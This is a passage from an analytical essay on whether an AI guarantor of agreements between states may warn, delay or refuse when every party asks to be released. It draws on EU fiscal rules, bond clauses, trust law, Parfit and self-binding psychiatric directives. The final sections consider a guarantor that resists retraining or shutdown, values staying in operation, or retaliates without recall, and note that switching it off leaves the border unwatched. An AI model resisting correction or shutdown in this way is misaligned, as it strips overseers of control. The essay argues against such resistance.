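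The Commission sued the ministers, and the European Court of Justice ruled in July 2004 (*Commission v Council*). The Court rejected the Commission's request to annul the ministers' refusal to issue the notices, because a vote that falls short of the required majority is not a decision. It did annul the suspension, which the ministers had tied to promises that France and Germany had made on their own initiative. This in effect replaced the recommendations already in force, which the ministers could change only if the Commission proposed it, and only in a vote open to all the Union's members, including those outside the euro. The Court held that the Council "cannot break free from the rules" of the treaty or those it had set for itself.

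The Court also accepted that a procedure can stall in practice when too few ministers vote for the next step. It left open whether ministers could ever have a duty to take that step. The ruling therefore barred releases that broke the rules, but ministers could still forgive a breach by failing to agree on a penalty.

If an AI guarantor collected the forfeits automatically, members would need enough votes to stop a penalty rather than to impose one. This would not have changed the result in November 2003, when the ministers who favoured suspension had exactly two-thirds of the votes. That result depended more on who could vote than on which side needed a majority.

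After the ruling, the original deadline of 2004 should have applied again. That December, the Commission decided to treat 2005 as the deadline because France and Germany "had reason to believe" that their extensions were valid. It also declared both countries on course to meet the 2005 deadline. *What remains of the stability pact and what next* notes that this was inconsistent with the Commission's own forecasts.

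In 2005 the ministers rewrote the pact. The new version set different medium-term budget targets for different countries, defined the special circumstances that justify more time, and allowed further extensions. This time they used the proper procedure, which required unanimity, so the countries that had opposed the suspension must have accepted the looser rules. Those countries had little to gain from a veto, because it would have kept a strict text that the others had already shown they would not enforce.

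It is unclear how much harm the change did. Several studies reviewed in the essay found that the rules had reduced deficits since the 1990s, which suggests that weakening them was risky. In 2005 it was too early to measure the effect.

### One veto or a majority

If every member must agree to a release, each can demand something in return for its consent. Governments that cannot pay their debts face the same problem. A government that owes 100 and can pay only 60 needs its creditors to accept less, but a creditor that refuses may get paid in full once the others have agreed, so each has a reason to hold out.

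Many government bonds now contain collective action clauses, which let a large majority of bondholders change the payment terms for everyone, including those who vote against (Octus, a financial information company). How the clause groups the votes affects how many bonds a fund needs to block a change. Suppose there are ten series of bonds worth 10 each, and a change needs 75 per cent approval. A fund can block the change to one series by buying bonds in it worth slightly more than 2.5 if each series votes separately, but it needs more than 25 if all the series vote together.

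Venezuela began restructuring its debts in May 2026. Most of its government's bonds have the older kind of clause, which lets a single series block a general deal, whereas most modern bonds pool the votes, according to the law firm Cleary Gottlieb's *Venezuela's Debt Restructuring*. The villagers could pool their votes too. If 400 households each had a veto over the small artillery range, any one of them could demand most of the governments' gain of 2.

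Majority voting exposes the minority to a different danger, that some voters may gain from a side deal. A bondholder that also sells the government oil equipment might vote for poor bond terms in return for a better supply contract. The other bondholders would bear the loss and get no share of the contract. A guarantor could require the same terms for every creditor and, if it could find out about side deals, exclude votes from anyone who had one. Equal terms protect bondholders fairly well because they all want money. They would protect villagers less well, since a general permission for troops hurts the family beside the road far more than the family on the hill.

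The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that wants to halt the race to build AI far smarter than people, has drafted a treaty that lets any member block an amendment. Under Article XIV, members consider an amendment only if at least a third of them support doing so, and a single negative vote defeats it. If the treaty's Executive Council recommends the amendment, it passes unless a member rejects it within 90 days, so silence counts as consent. If each of 100 members independently had a 2 per cent chance of objecting, an amendment would have only a 13 per cent chance of passing.

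The treaty's technical body can change definitions and methods with the support of a majority of the Executive Council. Only a fundamental change to an article's purpose, or to the voting rules, needs a full amendment. But much can depend on a definition. A later MIRI proposal, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), would ban members from training any AI system with more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. A council that raised this limit a hundredfold could release everyone from much of the ban without changing the treaty's stated purpose.

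Scher and colleagues have a good reason for wanting quick changes. Developers keep getting more capability out of the same amount of computing, so a limit that is safe one year may be too loose the next. Scher and colleagues give the first seats on their council to the United States and China alone, and they want modifications to need the consent of only a few parties. But that makes it as easy for the two governments to loosen the limit as to tighten it.

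The members could instead let a small council tighten the limit but require the consent of perhaps four-fifths of all members to loosen it. The guarantor could apply this rule to the training limit with little discretion, because it can tell whether a number has gone up or down. It would find it harder to apply the rule to a new definition of forbidden research, which might forbid one line of work and permit another. The higher threshold could also keep the ban in force after researchers had learned to build such systems safely. The members would also have to decide whether small countries should count for as much as large ones, since four-fifths of governments may not represent four-fifths of the people at risk.

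## Whether the guarantor may warn, delay or refuse when every party asks for release

Suppose the villagers have left the border strip and accepted full compensation, so only North and South still have a stake in it. Both governments, properly authorised and under no pressure, ask the guarantor to end the agreement and return their deposits. The guarantor has watched the strip for twenty years and expects both states to send in troops once it returns the deposits. Each would then get −2 a round instead of 0. Both governments have read this forecast and disagree with it.

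The guarantor should do as the two states ask if it serves them, but it has a reason to refuse if it serves the purpose they gave it, which was to keep both armies out. In the nineteenth century, English and American judges gave opposite answers to a similar question in cases about young men who wanted their inheritance early.

### Vautier's stock and Claflin's money

Richard Wright left £2,000 of East India Company stock to trustees, who were to save up the dividends until his great-nephew, Daniel Wright Vautier, turned 25 and then give him the stock and the dividends. Vautier turned 21 in March 1841 and wanted the stock at once. Other heirs argued that it would become his only if he lived to 25. In *Saunders v. Vautier* (1841), Lord Cottenham held in the High Court of Chancery that it was already his, so the trustees had to hand it over. The case gave its name to an English rule that adult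 beneficiaries of sound mind can together end a trust if everything in it belongs to them, even if its founder wanted it to continue.

Wilbur Claflin's will left his son Adelbert a third of what remained of his personal estate, with $10,000 to be paid at 21, another $10,000 at 25 and the rest at 30. Adelbert collected the first payment and sued for the rest before he was 25. He lost, although nobody else had any claim to the money. In *Claflin v. Claflin* (1889), the Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court reasoned that a man may give away his property on any lawful terms he likes, and that "nothing has happened which the testator did not anticipate". The court also thought the delay did some good, since Adelbert was less likely to spend money that trustees were holding. He could still sell his share, and his creditors could take it, but the court saw no reason to drop the restriction just because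 his father had not also prevented those things.

In both cases the man who set the terms was dead. Under section 411 of the Uniform Trust Code, a model law for American states, the rule depends on whether the settlor, the person who created the trust, consents to ending it. Under the Vermont General Assembly's version, *Modification or termination of noncharitable irrevocable trust by consent*, a court must end the trust if the settlor and all the beneficiaries consent, even if that defeats one of its material purposes. If the beneficiaries ask without the settlor, the court may end the trust only if no material purpose requires it to continue. The code's approach therefore resembles Vautier's case when the settlor joins the request and Claflin's when the settlor does not.

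According to the code's official comment, which the Kansas Judicial Council reprints, when the settlor and beneficiaries all agree, everybody with a possible interest in the trust has decided it is no longer needed. A trustee may object in court, but the trust can still end.

North and South are both settlors and beneficiaries, so on this model the guarantor should comply. The Maine Legislature's *Modification or termination of noncharitable irrevocable trust by consent* is stricter, because it also requires the court to find that the change is in the beneficiaries' best interests. A Maine judge who shared the guarantor's forecast might therefore refuse the two states' request, but would have the legislature's authority to do so.

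A guarantor can also sometimes serve a commitment's purpose by departing from its terms. Section 412 of the code lets a court alter a trust when, because of circumstances the settlor did not anticipate, the change would further the trust's purposes. A guarantor that followed this rule would let rescue boats into a flooded border zone where the states had banned soldiers, because the ban was meant to prevent an invasion.

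### Parfit's Russian

Section 411 assumes that the settlor who consents today is the person who set up the trust. That is less obvious in a case from *Later selves and moral principles* (Parfit, 1973). A young Russian socialist in the nineteenth century will inherit vast estates in several years. He wants to give the land to the peasants, but knows his ideals may fade. He signs a document that will give the land away automatically, and that he can revoke only with his wife's consent. He makes her promise to refuse if he ever asks, and tells her that if he loses his ideals, she should think that he has ceased to exist. His ideals do fade, and in middle age he asks for her consent to revoke the document.

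According to Parfit, most people believe that a person of sound mind can always release others from promises they made to him. A smoker who asks a friend never to give him a cigarette and later begs for one is a different case, because addiction clouds his judgement. The older Russian's judgement is not clouded, so his wife can think herself still bound only if, in some sense, he is not the man she made her promise to.

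Parfit's view of personal identity allows her to think so. On this view, a person's survival over time consists largely in psychological connections, such as memories, intentions and traits of character, which can be strong or weak. If they become weak enough, it may be more accurate to speak of a later self. The wife then owes her promise to the young man, who no longer exists to release her, much as a friend who has died cannot release someone from a promise to help his children. Parfit claims only that his view makes this conclusion more plausible.

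Beck (1989), in *Parfit and the Russians*, replies that the argument proves too much. If the older man is a different self, the young one gave away an estate that was not his. The wife has probably changed over twenty years too, so by the same reasoning her promise may have lapsed. If the connections have only weakened, some of her duty survives, but so does some of her husband's power to release her, and Beck sees no way to tell which should prevail.

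The older man in Parfit's Russian example probably has the better claim. Much of the sympathy for his wife's refusal may be sympathy for the peasants, who would lose the land. Suppose a young landowner who despises charity makes his wife promise to stop him if he ever becomes generous, and twenty years later he wants to give his land away. He has changed as much as the Russian, but few people would admire his wife for holding him to his earlier wishes. In both cases, the wife owes her husband a reminder of what he once asked for, and perhaps an argument for it.

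The case is weaker still for states, although Parfit compares people with nations. A nation's survival is also a matter of degree, and a historian may divide Russia's past into the Empire and the Soviet Union. After a revolution, South might count as a later self of the state that signed the border agreement. But new governments normally inherit the old ones' duties, because treaties would be of little use if they lapsed with each change of regime. New governments should then inherit the old ones' claims too, along with the power to give those claims up. A guarantor that held South's new rulers to the agreement but denied that they could help to end it would be inconsistent about whether South was still the same state.

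The same issue arises in smaller groups, though less dramatically. A company may replace all its directors and shareholders within thirty years, but its rules still determine who can act for it. Those rules are a better guide to who can release a commitment than any judgement about whether it is still essentially the same company.

### Refusal the parties asked for, and refusal they did not

The Russian gave his wife the power to refuse him. North and South could likewise write into their agreement that the guarantor must refuse any request for release during the first five years. If both states ask for release in year three, a guarantor that refuses is following their earlier instruction, although they now want to withdraw it. As Davis explains, ordinary contract law would let them withdraw it, so they would have to base the guarantor's power to refuse on something firmer, such as a trust.

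They should also say what the refusal is for. Lawyers often add "spendthrift" clauses to trusts with little thought. These clauses stop beneficiaries from selling their shares and creditors from seizing them. The Uniform Trust Code therefore does not presume that such a clause reflects a material purpose, though Kansas's drafting committee reversed this by deleting the word "not". A standard no-release clause that an AI system had copied into ten thousand agreements would also be weak evidence of what the states wanted. A sentence explaining that they feared making concessions in the months after a coup would be much better evidence.

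If the agreement does not cover refusal and the guarantor refuses because of its forecast, it is relying on its own judgement. The objection is that this is paternalistic, because it overrides people's choices for their own good. Here North and South both genuinely consent and no outsider will suffer, so the guarantor has no other ground for refusing. They may care about things the forecast leaves out, such as being free to move around their own territory. Even if the forecast is right, they are entitled to make the mistake.

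People do accept some paternalism. Forethought points out that children may not take on debts or marry, and gives an example of what can go wrong when adults are free to trade. In the 1990s the Russian government gave every citizen a voucher for a share of the national wealth. Most people were struggling with hyperinflation and knew little about shares, so they sold their vouchers almost immediately for trivial sums, and a small group of insiders became extremely rich.

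Blocking those sales might have helped the sellers. But many of them did not understand what they were selling, so a test for informed consent would have caught much of the problem. Two governments with their own analysts are better placed to understand what they are giving up. Forethought notes that reasonable people disagree about how paternalistic to be over organ donation, euthanasia and some elective surgery. A guarantor that chose its own standard for when to intervene would settle such disagreements for parties who had never asked it to.

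### Complying with a warning

Unless the parties have told it otherwise, the guarantor should comply, but it may warn them. A warning resembles the trustee's right to object in court, and it leaves the decision with the parties. It is most useful when the guarantor has information they lack. For example, its records might show that four of the last six crossings came within a year of a waiver.

The guarantor should give both states the same warning, privately and once. A public warning could stir up domestic opposition and so pressure the governments instead of informing them. If the guarantor kept issuing new warnings before acting, it would in effect be imposing a delay.

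Warning is harder when the information is confidential. Suppose the guarantor's cameras show that North is building barracks just outside the strip. Telling South would betray a confidence, and North may then stop admitting cameras, but if the guarantor stays silent, South signs without knowing the most important fact. The states should agree beforehand on what the guarantor may disclose when either of them considers a release. Without such a rule, the guarantor could tell both states only that it holds relevant information it is not free to share, which would probably lead South to question North.

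### What China's divorce rule shows about delay

A waiting period makes the parties decide twice. China has required one for divorces by agreement since 1 January 2021. Couples must wait 30 days after applying and then complete the divorce within the next 30 days. The rule does not apply to contested divorces, which go through the courts.

Divorces fell sharply at first. About 2.14 million were registered by agreement in 2021, around 43 per cent fewer than the year before (Cao 2022, *'Cooling-off' period credited for drop in divorces*). But divorces later rose again, reversing much of the fall. In the table, the totals for 2020 to 2023 come from The Star's *Divorces in China on the rise again despite mandatory cooling-off period* (2024), and the total for 2024 comes from Yicai Global (2025). Cheng (2025), in *China records 6.1m marriage registrations in 2024*, gives the number of agreed divorces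 in 2024 and its growth rate, from which the 2023 number can be calculated.

| Year | Divorces by agreement (millions) | All divorces, including court cases (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | about 3.8 | more than 4 |
| 2021 | 2.14 | 2.84 |
| 2023 | about 2.6 | 3.6 |
| 2024 | 2.62 | about 3.5 |

Agreed divorces reached 2.743 million in 2025, according to CGTN's *2025* (2026). That was still about 27 per cent below the 2020 level.

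The waiting period can explain only part of the fall in divorces. Chen (2022), in *Divorces Nearly Halved in China Last Year as Fewer People Wed*, reported that experts also pointed to the falling number of marriages. Annual registrations dropped from a peak of 13.5 million in 2013 (Global Times, *China registers 3.275 million marriages in H1, down 264,000 year-on-year*, 2026) to 6.1 million in 2024. The pandemic also disrupted marriages and closed some divorce registration offices in early 2020. Because of the closures, SHINE's *Cooling-off period credited with number of divorces nearly halving* (2021) compared the first half of 2021 with the same months of 2019, and still found a fall of about 47 per cent. Some couples may also have gone to court to avoid the wait. Subtracting the agreed divorces from the total leaves about 0.7 million court divorces in 2021 and a million in 2023.

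The earliest figures exaggerate the effect most. Sixth Tone's *‘Cool-Off Period’ Greatly Lowered Divorce Rate, China Says* (2021) reported a 72 per cent drop in divorces between the last quarter of 2020 and the first quarter of 2021. But couples who applied under the new rule in January could not divorce before the end of that month, and others had probably hurried to divorce before the rule began.

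Records of individual applications are more informative than national totals. In Guiyang, roughly a quarter of the couples who applied did not go through with the divorce, according to an official quoted by The Korea Times (2022). China Daily's *Cooling-off period cooling off divorce rates* repeated a higher figure from Wuhan, where 3,096 couples applied in January 2021 and 1,309 had divorced by 5 March, and concluded that about 58 per cent had given up. But by that date the deadline for completing a divorce had passed only for couples who applied in the first few days of January, so many of the others may have divorced later in March.

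Even Guiyang's quarter does not reliably show how many couples had acted rashly, because some couples dropped applications before the rule existed. A wait also gives each spouse a month to demand better terms. In the border zone, North could sign a release and then threaten to withdraw unless South paid it more. The guarantor could limit this by allowing each state only to confirm or cancel the original text, but North could still make the threat.

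A waiting period is worth having if

share who withdraw × loss each avoids > share who go ahead × cost of waiting

If a quarter of parties withdraw their requests, as in Guiyang, a delay is justified only when a mistaken release would do more than three times as much harm as a wait. That condition is easy to meet when two states are ending a twenty-year agreement, but much harder to meet when they are asking to send in rescue boats.

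Delay also does little for the deterrence problem, because a waiting period protects people who act in haste, while the damage from easy forgiveness comes mostly from people who plan ahead. If North crosses the border because it expects South to sell it a waiver, it will be willing to wait another 30 days for its deposit. South is not acting on impulse either, since it gains 5 by signing. A month's wait also would not stop South and the builder from switching to flat pay after the flood wall is finished, unless a flood arrived within that month.

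If the agreement doesn't provide for a delay, the guarantor may still take a few days to check signatures and send its warning. A delay of a year would amount to a refusal.

### Psychiatric patients who ask to be refused

In a *self-binding directive*, a patient with severe mental illness consents, while well, to hospital admission and treatment that they expect to refuse in a future crisis. *Opportunities and risks of self-binding directives* explains that the patient cannot revoke the directive in the circumstances for which they wrote it.

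In a British survey of 932 people with bipolar disorder, 77 per cent favoured self-binding directives and 10 per cent opposed them (Gergel, Das and colleagues, 2021, *Reasons for endorsing or rejecting self-binding directives in bipolar disorder*). Among the 463 supporters who gave usable reasons, 89 per cent said that illness distorted their thinking. Among the 65 opponents who did so, 40 per cent said that their thinking when unwell was still valid.

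Fewer than 6 per cent of the people invited completed the survey, so those with strong views may be overrepresented. The question also began by telling respondents that some people thought such a statement was a good idea. The survey measured approval of directives, not whether patients who used them did better.

*Opportunities and challenges of self-binding directives* (Scholten, Efkemann and colleagues, 2023) compared studies of patients, professionals and others in Germany, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom. Most participants favoured directives and worried about practical problems such as outdated instructions or pressure from relatives during drafting. Few raised the philosophers' objection that an earlier self cannot bind a later one.

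That may be because a bipolar episode usually ends, and the recovered patient can then approve of what the doctors did or change the directive. The Russian never returns to socialism, so nobody is left who could thank his wife. A state that has permanently changed its policy is more like the Russian.

Directives also rest on the prediction that the patient's judgement will be impaired when the directive is used. North and South are both thinking clearly in the case at the start of this section, so the psychiatric evidence does not support refusing their request. It supports refusal only in situations where the states have said they expect to judge badly. For example, they might tell the guarantor to reject any release signed within 60 days of a coup or a major terrorist attack. The guarantor could then apply the rule without assessing anyone's judgement.

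Dutch law, the only one of the three with explicit provisions for these directives, could serve as a model for such a clause. It requires an independent doctor to confirm that the patient is competent when making the directive. The directive must state the circumstances that trigger treatment, what the treatment will be, how long it may last and when it must stop. A no-release clause could meet similar conditions, with an expiry date to deal with outdated instructions. It should avoid the delay in the Dutch system, where legal authorisation can take more than four weeks even though the directive is meant to bring help early.

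### Whether a guarantor that refuses can still be corrected

A refusal achieves little if North and South can then switch the guarantor off. For a refusal to bind them, they would have to build a system that resists everyone with authority over it. AI safety researchers generally want the opposite, a *corrigible* system, which lets the people responsible for it retrain it or shut it down. They value this because training can produce goals or errors that nobody notices until the system is in use.

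South can still help to correct a faulty guarantor that resists only North, but nobody can correct one that resists both. A guarantor that refuses because the agreement requires it to may look the same as one that has misread the agreement or has come to value staying in operation. Both could explain that the parties are asking for what they once wanted to prevent. When two rivals who agree on little else both want a system shut down, their shared request is good evidence that something is wrong with it.

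Forethought considers AI systems that would retaliate against a breach even after retaliation had stopped making sense. It compares them to "Dead Hand", a mechanism for nuclear retaliation, but expects the AI version to be far less crude and to respond to small violations in proportion. Proportion helps if the violation is real, but if the system detects a violation that didn't happen, even a measured response is a mistake. Its owners would then have no way to call the response off, because the system is designed to ignore second thoughts.

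How much this matters depends on what the guarantor controls. In the border zone, a ban on waivers can raise each state's payoff from −2 to 0, so it is worth up to 4 a round to the two states together. If each round carries a one-in-a-thousand chance of a serious error that nobody can correct, the ban does more harm than good on average once such an error would do more than 4,000 in damage. A guarantor that holds two deposits of 10 could hardly do that much damage, but one that commands an army could. The ban's benefit is also often smaller than 4, because a forfeit paid to the victim deters most crossings without it.

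One reply is that the power to correct the guarantor need not include the power to cancel the deal. The guarantor could decline to sign a release and still let the states switch it off whenever they liked. The states' duties would continue after a shutdown, and a simple program would hold the deposits in a separate account and pay them out only on a ruling from a working guarantor or on a fixed date.

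The effect of a shutdown depends on what happens to the deposits. If they go back to the states, the states can release themselves for free by switching off the guarantor. If the program destroys them, the states lose 20 and will tolerate any fault that costs them less. Freezing the deposits until a repaired guarantor takes over avoids both problems, because the states gain no money from a shutdown and only have to wait.

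Retraining is harder to separate from cancellation. The states could train the guarantor to grant every release and call this a repair. To prevent that, they could agree on answers to a few hundred hypothetical disputes when they sign, and keep the account frozen unless the retrained system gives those answers. But the answers may be wrong. If they forbid all soldiers and make no exception for floods, a system retrained to admit rescue boats will fail the test, although both states want the change. A human panel could decide which changes were real repairs, but the panel would then have the power to refuse. The states could at least argue with the panel, and its members would not all share a fault in the guarantor's training, but the states could also bribe it.

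The separation also protects the money better than it protects the monitoring, because nobody watches the strip while the guarantor is off. Two states that both wanted troops there could shut the guarantor down for a year, send troops in, withdraw them and start it again. They would forfeit none of their frozen deposits, because nobody would have recorded the crossing. Independent cameras would help only until the states agreed to take them down.

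In a settlement like the one in *Freeing Thucydides*, where an AI system holds the parties' hard power, shutting down the system is almost impossible to separate from suspending the settlement. The system enforces the terms through its own activity, so the settlement stops as soon as the system does. Making the settlement safe from its members therefore means giving up the ability to shut the system down. The parties should keep the off switch, because they can negotiate a lost settlement again but may be unable to take an army back from a system that has gone wrong.
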